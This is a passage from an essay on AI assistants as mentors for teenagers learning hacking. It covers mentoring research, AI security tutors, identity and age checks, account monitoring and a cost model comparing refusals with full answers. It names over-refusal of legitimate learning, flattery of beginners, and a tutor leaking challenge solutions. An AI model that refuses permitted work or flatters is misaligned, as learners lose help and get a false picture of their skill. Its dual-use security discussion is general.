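*The effects of adult mentoring interventions for children and young people* (Lakshminarayanan, Skinner and colleagues, 2022) found that mentoring improved the odds of a good result on offending by a factor of 1.22. If 30 in 100 young people would otherwise offend, about 26 would offend with a mentor. However, the reviewers had low confidence in 28 of the 37 studies behind this estimate and saw signs of publication bias. Interviews and other qualitative research in the review suggested that short programmes and badly managed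 endings made mentoring less useful.

### When help seemed to do harm

In 1939 the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study began providing counsellors for boys in two Massachusetts cities. Psychologists matched boys aged 5 to 13 in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*). Counsellors visited the boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored them, took them on trips and advised their families. The other boys received no special services.

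The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men 30 years later. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) reports that two-thirds of the men who had received help and answered a questionnaire said it had done them good. Their records did not support this. Equal numbers in the two groups had a conviction, but among men with criminal records, 78% of those who had received help had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the others. Among the men who had died, those who had received help died six years earlier on average. Among the men who replied, 29% of those who had received help had professional or white-collar jobs, compared with 43% of the others.

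McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the clear ones all favoured the boys who had received no help. Welsh and colleagues followed the men into old age and found no significant difference in how many had died or how early. They did not examine whether the men had continued to offend.

The study is a good reason not to judge an AI mentor by how much teenagers like it. McCord suggested that the boys might have come to depend on help that later stopped, or that the programme had raised hopes that their later lives did not fulfil. She found some support only for the second idea, because the men who had received help were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages. An assistant that tells every beginner they have a brilliant career ahead could raise hopes in the same way.

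McCord later proposed another explanation with Thomas Dishion and François Poulin. *When interventions harm* (1999) argued that programmes which bring delinquent teenagers together can make their behaviour worse through "deviancy training". For example, when a boy boasts about stealing and the others laugh, the group learns that stealing wins approval. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, boys whose counsellors sent them to summer camp more than once did much worse than their matched partners. But the counsellors chose whom to send, and may have chosen boys who were already getting into trouble.

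The other main evidence comes from a trial that put high-risk teenagers into therapy groups. Poulin, Dishion and Burraston (2001) reported that smoking and delinquency rose over the next three years, especially among participants who had shown little delinquency at the start. If this result holds more widely, a curious beginner with no record could be harmed more by joining a group of young offenders than the offenders would be.

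The evidence that such groups cause harm is disputed. Weiss, Caron and colleagues, in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth* (2005), ran 18 new statistical tests across many studies, and 17 did not support the claim of harm. They also noted that breath tests in the therapy trial had not clearly confirmed the rise in smoking. Teenagers at risk of offending probably see delinquent friends anyway, and a weekly session adds little to that time.

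### Is one-to-one help safer?

An assistant usually talks to one learner at a time, without the usual source of deviancy training, other teenagers who laugh at the boast. That does not make the help safe. Most of the help in the Cambridge-Somerville study was one-to-one too. Weiss and colleagues also describe an experiment in which volunteers at an American juvenile court befriended some young offenders and tutored others. Compared with offenders on ordinary probation, those with a volunteer friend had more contact with the police, and those with a tutor reported committing more offences. The volunteers had little training or supervision, which may explain the results.

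The assistant could also encourage rule-breaking, as admiring friends do. Gottfredson studied after-school programmes in which the most effective group leaders sometimes responded warmly when students spoke in favour of breaking rules. In programmes where this happened, students came to see illegal and risky behaviour as more normal than a control group did. If a teenager says they guessed a teacher's password, an assistant that praises their ingenuity might have a similar effect. It could instead ask whose account it was and save the praise for what they do on a practice machine.

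### AI tutors in security courses

*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of an AI tutor for hacking. In the spring of 2025, 309 students at an American public university sent the tutor 142,526 messages while working on 383 capture-the-flag challenges. Most knew little about security, but all had taken programming courses, so they were better prepared than many beginners.

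The tutor helped with real attack techniques. In one challenge, students had to trick a web page into running a command its author had not intended. The university's platform gave each student an isolated practice machine with a secret piece of text hidden on it. The tutor could see the student's files and recent commands. It was instructed to ask guiding questions, avoid giving away answers and decline requests unrelated to the challenge. When in doubt, it was to send the student to the course's online community.

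This largely solves the problem of authorisation, because the platform's operator has agreed to every attack the tutor helps with. A general assistant usually has only the learner's word that the target is a practice machine. A company could get the same assurance by linking its assistant to a practice platform, although the learner could still use the technique elsewhere.

*CyberBOT* (2025) describes a more cautious course assistant that focuses on defence and has guardrails to flag or reject potentially harmful answers. That may suit a course on protecting networks better than it suits a student working on a capture-the-flag challenge, who has to attack something.

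Only 3.5% of the messages to the university's tutor asked for a complete solution, but in a sample of 379 conversations, the tutor's last reply gave the solution away about 15% of the time. Students completed slightly more challenges when they asked focused questions than when they pasted in errors and waited for an explanation. The gap was under one percentage point in the introductory module and 14 points in the most advanced. Stronger students probably ask better questions, which would explain part of the gap.

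The tutor had no measurable effect on grades. Students who used it regularly in a module scored 0.2 percentage points higher than those who hardly used it, with a margin of error of about two points. This was not an experiment, so struggling students may have used the tutor more, which would hide some of its benefit.

About 56% of the students said the tutor helped them understand concepts, but most of those who compared it with human teaching assistants rated the humans higher. Over half (57%) stopped using it or used it less, most often because it was poor at the harder challenges. It ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken, so a tutor built today would probably handle hard material better, but it might also give away answers more easily.

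Assistants can also help people stay in a contest they would otherwise leave. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes an occasional player at a 2026 contest who ran into an unfamiliar restriction on the code they could use. An AI assistant named the type of restriction and suggested a general approach, without solving the challenge. This is one player's experience, but it is a good example of how to give a learner a hint.

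In trials in other subjects, AI tutors have had mixed effects on learning. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi report a small trial at five British secondary schools. Pupils with an AI tutor had a 66% success rate on new problems in later topics, compared with 61% for pupils who had only human tutors. In randomised trials published in 2026, Google DeepMind found that an AI tutor used under teachers' direction raised maths scores in Sierra Leone, whereas Liu and colleagues found that access to one lowered grades at an American university.

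### A month of mentoring

Suppose the 15-year-old in England sends request D, about practising on a machine built to be attacked, and a few days later sends request E, about writing a cheat for an online game. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could turn the two requests into a month of lessons, though nobody has tested such a plan.

| Week | What the learner does | Where the assistant stops helping |
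|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets up a practice machine at home and tries an easy exercise | The target is somebody else's system |
| 2 | Writes a small game, cheats at it and then fixes the weakness | The cheat is for an online game |
| 3 | Learns to report a flaw | The learner wants to explore a real flaw further |
| 4 | Joins a club or a beginners' contest | The contest forbids help from AI |

In the first week, the assistant helps the learner set up a practice machine isolated from the rest of the household's network. They choose an exercise about a web page that accepts whatever visitors type into it without checking it. Before they begin, the assistant asks, "Who owns this, and have they agreed?" The answer is easy this time, because the learner owns the machine. The assistant then explains the idea, asks what the learner expects to happen and gives a hint after each serious attempt.

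The same question is harder in the second week, when the learner asks for the game cheat. The publisher owns the servers and has not given permission, so the assistant declines to write the cheat. Instead, it suggests that the learner write a simple game that keeps the player's score in a file. The learner changes the file to get a perfect score, then works out how the game could detect the change. The exercise offers much of what attracts people to cheats, and it teaches why publishers prefer to keep scores on their own servers.

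In the third week, the learner practises by writing a report on their own game: what the flaw is, what somebody could do with it and how to fix it. Then they open their homework page at school and see another pupil's marks. The assistant advises them to close the page, copy nothing and tell the teacher responsible, and it helps them write a message:

"When I opened my homework page today, I could see another pupil's marks. I've closed the page and haven't shown anyone. Could you pass this on to whoever runs the site?"

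The learner now wants to find out whether everyone's marks are visible. The assistant should not help with that, because the school has not agreed to a test and already has enough information to investigate. If nobody replies, the learner can ask a parent or another teacher to follow up. It is useful to plan for this because one offender in *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* began selling security holes after companies mostly ignored his reports.

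In the last week, the assistant helps the learner find a computing club at school or a capture-the-flag contest for beginners, and suggests telling a parent about it. Gottfredson found that teenagers encouraged each other's bad behaviour more during loosely organised activities, so a contest with set tasks may be better than an open chat group. The learner should also check whether the contest allows AI. If it does not, the assistant can help them prepare and talk through their mistakes afterwards.

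The assistant should refuse some requests at any stage of the mentoring. A learner who asks how to hide their traces after an intrusion probably has a real target in mind, because nobody investigates a practice machine at home. If the learner says they want to hurt someone, the assistant should also withhold help that would otherwise be harmless, such as explaining what software that person's website runs on. If the learner has already broken into something, the assistant can urge them to stop and speak to a parent or a lawyer.

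In most of these cases the assistant can decline the task and continue the lessons. A learner who asks for an online cheat in week two has made a common mistake, and ending the mentoring then would withdraw help just when it had become useful.

### Would it train offenders?

The most serious objection is that some learners will use what they learn to commit crimes. VU Amsterdam's *ICT students exhibit both positive and negative online behaviour* (2022) reports a survey of 892 Dutch computing students aged 15 to 25. A narrow majority had recently committed an offence online. Many of the offences were simple, such as guessing a password or copying files, but more technical hacking was also quite common.

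This does not show that the courses caused the offences. People who enjoy experimenting with computers are more likely to take such a course and also more likely to guess someone else's password, and the survey had no comparison group of similar young people on other courses. The students who offended also used their skills to help others, such as by reporting security weaknesses. The small Australian survey of younger pupils included too few hackers to show whether skill and offending are linked.

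No study here measures whether teaching someone to hack makes them more likely to offend. Even if mentoring reduces the number of offenders, those who remain may be more capable. Suppose 20 of 1,000 learners would commit a computer crime without mentoring, and 16 would with it. If the extra skill lets each offender do more than 25% more damage, the total damage goes up.

The risk depends heavily on what the assistant teaches. A beginner in their first month does not need to learn how to turn a newly discovered weakness into a working attack. An assistant can keep to well-known weaknesses on practice machines and give partial answers when a request goes further.

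### Dependence, flattery and human contact

Learners who can always ask for the next step may never learn to find it on their own. Tompkins and colleagues cite an experiment in which school pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later did worse in exams without it than pupils who had never had access. They also cite evidence that a better-designed tutor can reduce this harm. One option is to give less detailed hints as the learner improves. In the university course, 11 students said they had stopped using the tutor or used it less because they had outgrown it, which is what a good mentor would hope for.

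Withholding too much is also a mistake. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a programming tutor that limits its help, partly because students who extract answers learn substantially less. Its designers still consider blocking an honest request the worse error, and they let the system flag for revision at most 5% of exchanges in which a student genuinely wants help. A security tutor could adopt a similar cap on flagged exchanges for work on practice machines, where a wrong answer can do little damage.

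Flattery can be harmful even when the work is lawful, because a beginner who hears that a simple exercise was brilliant may overestimate their skill and try the same technique on a real system. Specific feedback is safer, such as "You found the weakness, but your fix would still let someone change the score." The learner can also test the assistant's advice on the practice machine and discover that it is sometimes wrong.

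Some learners may find an assistant easier to talk to than a person. Students in the university course liked being able to ask the AI tutor questions at any time, and a few mentioned that it did not judge them. The same qualities could lead a lonely teenager to stay home and talk to the assistant instead of meeting people. One student who cut back on the tutor became more active in the course's online community, which the student found "much more useful and constructive". The club in week four is meant to encourage the same shift. It may not work, because an assistant can only recommend a club, not accompany a nervous newcomer to it.

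### Memory and duty of care

The month of lessons depends on the assistant remembering earlier sessions, but the university's tutor kept no memory between challenges. An assistant like that would not notice that someone who was practising at home last week is now asking about the school's network. However, storing those sessions would give the company a record of a teenager's mistakes, some of which might be crimes. The learner should be able to see and delete what the assistant remembers, although this would also let someone hide a change of target.

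Even if an assistant remembers a learner, that does not make anyone responsible for them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues list supervising mentors, involving parents, ending the mentoring properly and providing follow-up support among the things that help mentoring work. If a human mentor is worried about a child, the programme's staff can ring the family. An assistant may have no adult to contact, and the company could withdraw the model or close the account halfway through the month.

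A school or club could supply some of what is missing by choosing the exercises, naming an adult learners can go to, and continuing to meet after the lessons end. A teenager using an assistant alone at home would have none of this, so the assistant should say plainly when a problem needs an adult's help.

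## Age checks, identity checks and account monitoring

The adult who runs a school computing club knows how old its members are and may notice when one starts asking about the school's network. An AI company starts with much less information. It can estimate a user's age, ask for identity documents and look for patterns in an account's past conversations, all of which could help it tell a learner from an attacker. But companies designed the identity checks for security professionals and the age checks mainly for other dangers, such as self-harm, so both suit curious beginners poorly.

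### Identity checks for security work

OpenAI began a pilot scheme for verified security users in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the scheme as a way to refuse fewer dual-use requests, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code".

The scheme is now called Daybreak. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), Daybreak launched in May and added two tiers, Blue and Red, in August. Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or checking that a security update works. Red covers penetration testing and writing exploits, and is open only to organisations. Individuals who want to join Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and own a compatible hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI gave existing members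 until 1 October 2026 to meet the security requirements.

According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the identity check covers a government document and other signals, such as the health of the person's device. The hardware key then protects the account, because anyone who stole a verified account would also get its privileges.

For individuals who pass, Blue reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards.

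Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to incidents, confirming weaknesses | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
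| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |

Individual applicants show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Unlike OpenAI, it includes its strongest released models, such as Mythos 5.2, in the lowest tier. Every tier prohibits denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose, so even a verified user would not get help with request B, the program to knock a friend's console offline.

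### Three applicants

Suppose three people want an assistant to coach them through breaking into a practice machine: the 15-year-old in England, a 20-year-old computing student, and a 35-year-old warehouse worker who has taught herself from free websites. If the standard safeguards block some of the coaching, each might try to get verified.

| Applicant | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's programme |
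|---|---|---|
| 15-year-old | Too young | Too young even for an ordinary Claude account |
| University student | Can apply for Blue | Can apply for Defense Access, but not with a student card as ID |
| Self-taught adult | Can apply for Blue | Can apply for Defense Access |

The two adults can probably produce a passport and pay for a plan, but describing their security work is harder. Anthropic's examples of suitable individuals are independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and people who maintain open-source software, and someone who has solved 50 practice exercises is none of these. Anthropic might still approve them, but the exercise is a small penetration test, and both companies reserve penetration testing for tiers open only to organisations. To reach Anthropic's Red Team tier through her own small firm, the warehouse worker would need, among other things, a business registration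 at least a year old and two testers with professional certificates.

The student's university could apply to Anthropic as an organisation. Defense Access has no default limit on users, so a lecturer might get it for a class on analysing malicious software. Getting access for a class on penetration testing would be harder, because Red Team Access requires background checks and devices the organisation controls, and covers only the team named in the application. Anthropic also ordinarily approves only work on an organisation's own systems. A practice network built by the university should qualify, though Anthropic does not discuss teaching.

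Neither scheme has a student tier or a route for a school class of 15-year-olds. OpenAI's *Codex for university students* gives verified students in the United States and Canada $100 of credit for its coding agent, but the credit is for ordinary programming and does not loosen the security safeguards.

A practice platform could in principle get verified on its learners' behalf, since it owns every machine they attack. But Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products whose customers can prompt the model, so a platform cannot yet build a tutor on Anthropic's verified access. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak in services for outside customers and directs companies that want this to a separate partner programme.

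Beginners can do a lot without verification. Anthropic says all its users can ask its public models to find weaknesses in their own source code. OpenAI's standard access covers secure code review. The American university's capture-the-flag tutor also ran on an ordinary model.

### Is it worth checking who people are?

A company that knows nothing about its users has to set one limit for all of them. Verification lets Anthropic allow some of the high-risk dual-use work that its public classifiers block. People who have shown their passport may also hesitate to attack anyone, because they know the company can identify them.

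However, a passport shows who somebody is but not whether they have permission to test a particular system. Anthropic asks in-house teams seeking Red Team Access for confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Individuals seeking Defense Access only have to describe their work and accept the terms. OpenAI likewise tells Daybreak members to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but it mostly has to take their word for it.

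Verified people can also commit crimes. The alleged ringleader of the South Korean data thefts used to work for a security company, so he could have written a convincing application. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Request Daybreak Access* form that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Users also give up some privacy. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that Anthropic may collect information including an image of the identity document, the ID number and the date of birth. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside company, Persona, holds the images, and that Anthropic can look at them when it reviews an appeal but does not train models on them. Most members of the Cyber Verification Program must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. A professional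 may consider this a normal part of the job, but a learner might not want a company to keep a record of clumsy early experiments with their verified name.

Some honest people cannot get verified. Daybreak is not available in every region, and support staff cannot overrule a failed check. After OpenAI corrected a fault in its verification process, it removed some Blue members' access, apologised and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of success.

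Excluded users may go to a competitor. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that a restriction on Anthropic's most powerful models was a "very blunt instrument" that would put people off American companies and help Chinese ones. Woodward was not talking about beginners, but they have even less reason to stay, because a model that doesn't verify its users can answer most of their questions.

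Verification therefore seems worthwhile for professionals, despite its faults. It does little for beginners, and it would harm them if companies required it for ordinary explanations.

### Age prediction and under-18s

Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18, while OpenAI admits teenagers from 13. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* describes how app stores in some American states now tell the company when a user is under age. Anthropic may also ban an account that turns out to belong to a minor. OpenAI argues in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that shutting teenagers out would be like keeping an earlier generation off the internet until adulthood. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument fits what is known about young hackers, who often begin experimenting well before 18.

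A minimum age also gives younger users a reason to hide their age. A 15-year-old using Claude who mentions a maths teacher might lose the account, whereas one who claims to be a 25-year-old consultant might keep it. If users hide their age, Claude is less likely to know that it should explain the law simply or suggest talking to a parent.

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a feature to consumer ChatGPT accounts that estimates whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals including the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. Since August, OpenAI has automatically given a version called ChatGPT for Teens to users whose stated age is 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18.

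The added protections for teenagers concern dangers other than hacking. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content as higher-risk areas. Hacking is not on that list or among the six topics in the teen safety policies that OpenAI released for outside developers, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) describes. "Dangerous activities" could conceivably include breaking into a school's network, but the company's examples are things like viral challenges. A teenager who asks about hacking therefore probably gets much the same security rules as an adult.

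This omission may be for the best, because if OpenAI declared hacking a higher-risk subject for minors, its models might refuse more of their questions, including harmless ones. The general principles for teenagers already suggest a better approach. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) tells models not to talk down to teenagers or treat them as adults, to encourage support from people offline, and to take care when someone wants to keep unsafe behaviour secret. In response to request C, a model could explain that testing the school's website needs permission and suggest that the pupil involve a teacher. OpenAI could add an example like that without making its models more restrictive.

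Two features of the teen version are also useful for learning security. Study mode guides learners with questions instead of giving them the answer, which suits work on a practice machine. Code run by ChatGPT's agent can connect to online services by default, but parents who link their account to a teenager's can turn this off. That would keep a careless experiment from reaching anyone else's computer, although the teenager could copy the program and run it at home.

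### When the age estimate is wrong

Sherwood News, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's age estimation had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Teenagers misclassified this way would not get the teen version. The system may have improved since.

Age detection can also mistake adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teen version and had to provide a selfie or an identity document to get out. OpenAI knowingly accepted some of these errors when it decided to treat people as under 18 if it was unsure of their age. An adult beginner who asks about games, cheats and school websites might well be classified as a minor, though OpenAI does not reveal how much weight it gives to any topic.

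These mistakes matter less for questions about hacking than for, say, violent role-play, because the security rules appear to be similar in both versions. They would matter much more if a company used age estimates to decide who may learn about security, because it would turn away some adults and still let in about one teenager in eight. Age estimates are better suited to adjusting the explanation, since an adult who gets a plain account of the law loses very little.

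### What a pattern of conversations reveals

A system that judges one message at a time would miss a pattern spread across several. Suppose a pupil asks on Monday which software schools tend to use for their websites. On Wednesday the pupil pastes in an error message from a login page and asks what it means, and on Friday asks how long websites keep records of their visitors. Each question is ordinary, but together they suggest that the pupil may be trying to get into a particular site and is worried about leaving traces.

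The pattern can also suggest an innocent explanation. If the same account had spent a month on practice exercises, the error message might well come from the latest one. A monitor with access to the whole history is more likely to recognise honest work, provided the developer designs it to check for innocent explanations as well as suspicious ones.

The clearest published example concerns propaganda. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user had also asked it to edit status reports, and OpenAI used these to piece together a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. Editing a report looks harmless, and OpenAI would have learned nothing about the operation if ChatGPT had refused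 to do it.

Companies also monitor for hacking. OpenAI uses automated classifiers to detect signs of suspicious activity, and Anthropic's verification programme normally requires that people be able to review automated safety flags. Anthropic's study of banned accounts shows that such systems find real offenders, but it doesn't show how many innocent users they flag.

Account monitoring could flag many innocent people, because attackers are rare. Suppose a million accounts ask about security, and 200 of them belong to people planning an attack. A monitor that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 180 attackers and 9,998 innocent people. Fewer than two in every 100 flagged accounts would belong to an attacker. Human reviewers can clear many of the innocent accounts, but they usually have to judge from the conversations alone.

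### Restrictions, bans and reports to the police

The mildest response to a suspicious request is to restrict what the assistant does. OpenAI may temporarily limit access or pass the request to another model, and Anthropic can reduce or withdraw a verified user's privileges. Both companies can also ban the user's account.

The best-documented decision about whether to report a user to the police preceded a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the attacker's account. Human reviewers examined the account and the company banned it, but OpenAI told a Canadian minister that they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that would have justified a report. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later apologised for not alerting the police, according to DW.

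The person also had a second account. A ban does not stop someone from coming back, just as many booter sites returned within days of being closed. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that OpenAI has since promised to notify police sooner, even if a user names no target or time.

The lesson of Tumbler Ridge does not apply directly to hacking. When the possible harm is a killing, it may be right to report many people who would never have hurt anyone. A 15-year-old who wants to knock a friend offline is far less dangerous, and a police report could harm the teenager more than the attack would harm the friend. An apparent plan to disable a hospital's computers would be different, because people could die.

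Police investigating an intrusion can ask the company for records. OpenAI (2026) gives user data to governments only in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. A teenager's conversations could therefore become evidence even if the company never reported anything.

### Does a ban label the person?

A ban could have some of the labelling effect that criminologists worry about, but it is a much weaker signal than a police visit because it comes from a company, creates no criminal record, and usually stays between the company and the user. A lonely teenager could still take it to mean that they are not welcome in respectable places, and some teenagers might boast about it, though nobody has studied either effect.

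How a ban is explained probably matters as much as the ban itself. Anthropic lists both being under 18 and repeatedly breaking its rules as reasons for banning an account. A pupil who loses an account after asking about the school's website, and is not told why, may conclude that the question was criminal when the problem was their age. *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, published by Tech Policy Press, draws on tests of AI models for harms to young people and reports that teenagers treated the tone of a refusal as a sign of whether a system was judging them. A ban notice would be less likely to make users feel judged if it named the rule, explained how to appeal and, for a first lapse, gave a date when access would return.

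### Telling a parent, or Cyber Choices

An assistant can suggest that a teenager talk to a parent, or the company can contact the parent itself. OpenAI contacts parents in a few situations. Its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists serious concerns about self-harm, disordered eating and violence, but not hacking. The parent learns what kind of concern it is but cannot read the conversation. This works only while the two accounts are linked, and either person can unlink them.

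There is a case for also notifying parents about serious attempts at computer crime. Vidhya Ramalingam, whose organisation Moonshot works to prevent violence, says that notifying parents gives families "the chance to step in early and seek help". The same might be true for hacking, since a parent could often raise the subject much sooner than the police.

If a company notified parents about every suspicious question, most of the notices would be about curiosity. Some parents would overreact, and teenagers would switch to an assistant that doesn't notify parents. A company might reasonably notify parents only when a teenager keeps trying to attack a real system after the assistant has explained the law, and a human reviewer confirms it. By then the company would probably be considering a ban anyway, and the notice would at least let the parent know why.

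Referral to Cyber Choices calls for even more restraint, because the National Crime Agency runs it. An assistant can usefully tell a British teenager about the programme's website on lawful ways to use computing skills, as long as it says that the police run the programme. If a company automatically passed names to the programme, many teenagers who would have stopped anyway would have their first contact with the police. The Dutch Halt experiment suggests that even a mild official programme can increase reoffending, and there is less reason to take that risk with teenagers who have only asked questions.

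The assistant should usually leave the decision to the teenager and make it easier for them to talk to someone. If a pupil has already guessed a teacher's password, it could help them work out what to say at home that evening. If they are frightened of their parents, it could suggest talking to another relative or a teacher they trust.

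## Comparing the responses and testing them

A full answer can help attackers, and a refusal can send learners to worse teachers. A simple model can compare these harms, but its results depend on its inputs, which are invented here.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Share of askers who mean harm | 1% |
| u | How much a full answer raises each one's chance of causing a loss (the uplift) | To be worked out |
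| L | Size of that loss | 1 |
| d | Share of the other askers whom a refusal sends to a criminal community | 2% |
| k | How much the community raises their chance of causing a loss | 5% |
| l | Size of that loss | 1 |
| b | Value of the learning that each harmless asker loses | 0 |

Refusing does better than a full answer when:

m·u·L > (1 − m)(d·k·l + b)

The left side is the expected loss per asker from answering, and the right side is the expected loss from refusing.

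Suppose 100,000 people send the request, so 1,000 mean harm and 99,000 do not. If the assistant refuses, 2% of the 99,000, or 1,980 people, end up in a criminal community. About 5% of those, or 99 people, then cause a loss. A full answer does the same damage if 99 of the 1,000 attackers succeed only because of it. The break-even value of u is therefore about 9.9%.

If a successful attacker causes ten times as much harm as a displaced learner, ten successful attackers do about as much damage as 99 displaced learners, and the break-even falls to about 1%. Setting b, the harm of a lost lesson, at zero favours refusal. If a lost lesson were a thousandth as bad as a crime, the 99,000 lost lessons would count as much as 99 crimes, and the original break-even would double to 19.8%.

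A partial answer can do better than either extreme. Suppose that a full answer has an uplift of 10%, while a partial answer cuts this to 2% and sends only 0.5% of harmless askers to criminal communities:

| Reply | Losses caused by attackers, per 100,000 askers | Losses caused by displaced learners | Expected loss per asker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 100 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| Refusal | 0 | 99 | 0.0010 |
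| Partial answer | 20 | 25 | 0.00045 |

The partial answer scores best because, under the invented values, it avoids most of both harms. Refusal scores better once the loss from an attacker is more than about 3.7 times the loss from a displaced learner.

The model also sorts people into two fixed groups, although many young offenders drift between lawful and unlawful behaviour. It leaves out the angry teenager who calms down after a refusal, the harmless learner who later misuses a full answer, and the attacker who becomes more dangerous after moving to a forum. It has no term for mentoring that makes a learner less likely to offend.

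### Which inputs have any evidence

Uplift has the most evidence, but the model needs a comparison with the other sources a refused person could use, and trials seldom make one. It also needs the chance of a real loss rather than the chance of finishing an exercise.

AI companies could estimate m from their conversation records, but Anthropic does not give the ratio of benign to harmful requests among those its classifiers block. For d, chat logs show that some people leave after a refusal, but they don't show where those people go.

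The evidence on k is indirect. In VU Amsterdam's survey of Dutch computing students, about half did not know whether their school friends had committed computer offences. Students' own offending was more closely related to what they believed their friends did than to what the friends actually did. If such beliefs influence behaviour, a forum full of boasts could raise k even if most members rarely offend. But students who offend may also assume that their friends do too.

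Average losses are hard to estimate because, as Linder and colleagues point out, a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. If 99 attacks each cause a loss of 1 and the hundredth causes a loss of 1,000, the average loss is about 11. A company that based L on typical cases would set it far too low.

Linder and colleagues' five scales cover several of the same inputs. They estimate how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success, which is close to u, by combining the model's contribution to an attack with the expertise required. Their risk scale corresponds to L, their defensive benefit scale is related to b, and the frequency of legitimate requests gives some indication of m. Nothing in the framework corresponds to d or k, so a company could apply it perfectly without considering where people go after being refused.

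### Applying the model to requests A, B and C

An encyclopaedia explains how a denial-of-service attack works, so the uplift from answering request A is close to zero. If u is 0.1% and the other values stay the same, refusing does better only if it sends fewer than about one harmless asker in 5,000 to a criminal community. The rate may well be that low, because a refused person can read the encyclopaedia too. When good alternatives are easy to find, both u and d are small, and the choice depends mostly on b. For request A, answering is better if each lost lesson matters more than about one hundred-thousandth of a crime.

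Most people who send request B, for a program to knock a friend's console offline, probably intend to use it. If m is 90%, only 10,000 of every 100,000 people refused are harmless, and about ten of those go on to cause a loss. The program would do more damage than the refusal if it enabled more than ten attacks among the other 90,000 people, or one in 9,000. Booters already sell such attacks, which lowers the uplift, but it is probably still above that threshold.

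For request C, how to check the school's website for weaknesses, which response does least harm depends on how much the assistant explains. Suppose that 0.5% of askers have a grudge, and that an intrusion is ten times as bad as a displaced learner's offence because it exposes pupils' records. Full instructions that raise an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points would cause harm equal to 500 such offences per 100,000 askers, compared with about 100 for a refusal. A partial answer that raises the chance by 0.5 points and sends 0.5% of harmless askers to criminal communities would cause about 50. If it raised the chance by more than about 1.5 points, refusing would be better, so an assistant that gives a partial answer has to be careful about which details it includes.

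### What refusal benchmarks leave out

Companies often test refusals with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with rules for scoring the replies. Campbell and colleagues describe what several benchmarks measure. HarmBench tests whether models help with dangerous tasks and counts every refusal as a success. OR-Bench measures only over-refusal, while FORTRESS covers both kinds of error. CyberSecEval 2 includes a false refusal rate for artificial security challenges.

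These benchmarks can't measure d or k because they end with the model's reply and don't track what users do next, such as a curious teenager turning to a forum. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on HarmBench, whatever its refusals led real people to do.

Some newer tests go past the assistant's first reply. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) starts with a request that seems harmful but has a harmless purpose, and checks whether the model becomes more helpful as the user explains that purpose. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports 2,550 conversations in which 17 chatbots received a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Whenever a chatbot recommended outside help, the next message declined it, and the researchers counted how many times the chatbot persisted. Such tests could improve how an assistant redirects users, but they still measure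 only what the assistant does.

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that benchmark scores often fail to predict how safe a system is in use, because that depends on who is using it and why. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes testing which harmful tasks a person and an AI can accomplish together. Such tests would help to estimate u, but estimating d and k would also require following people after they are refused.

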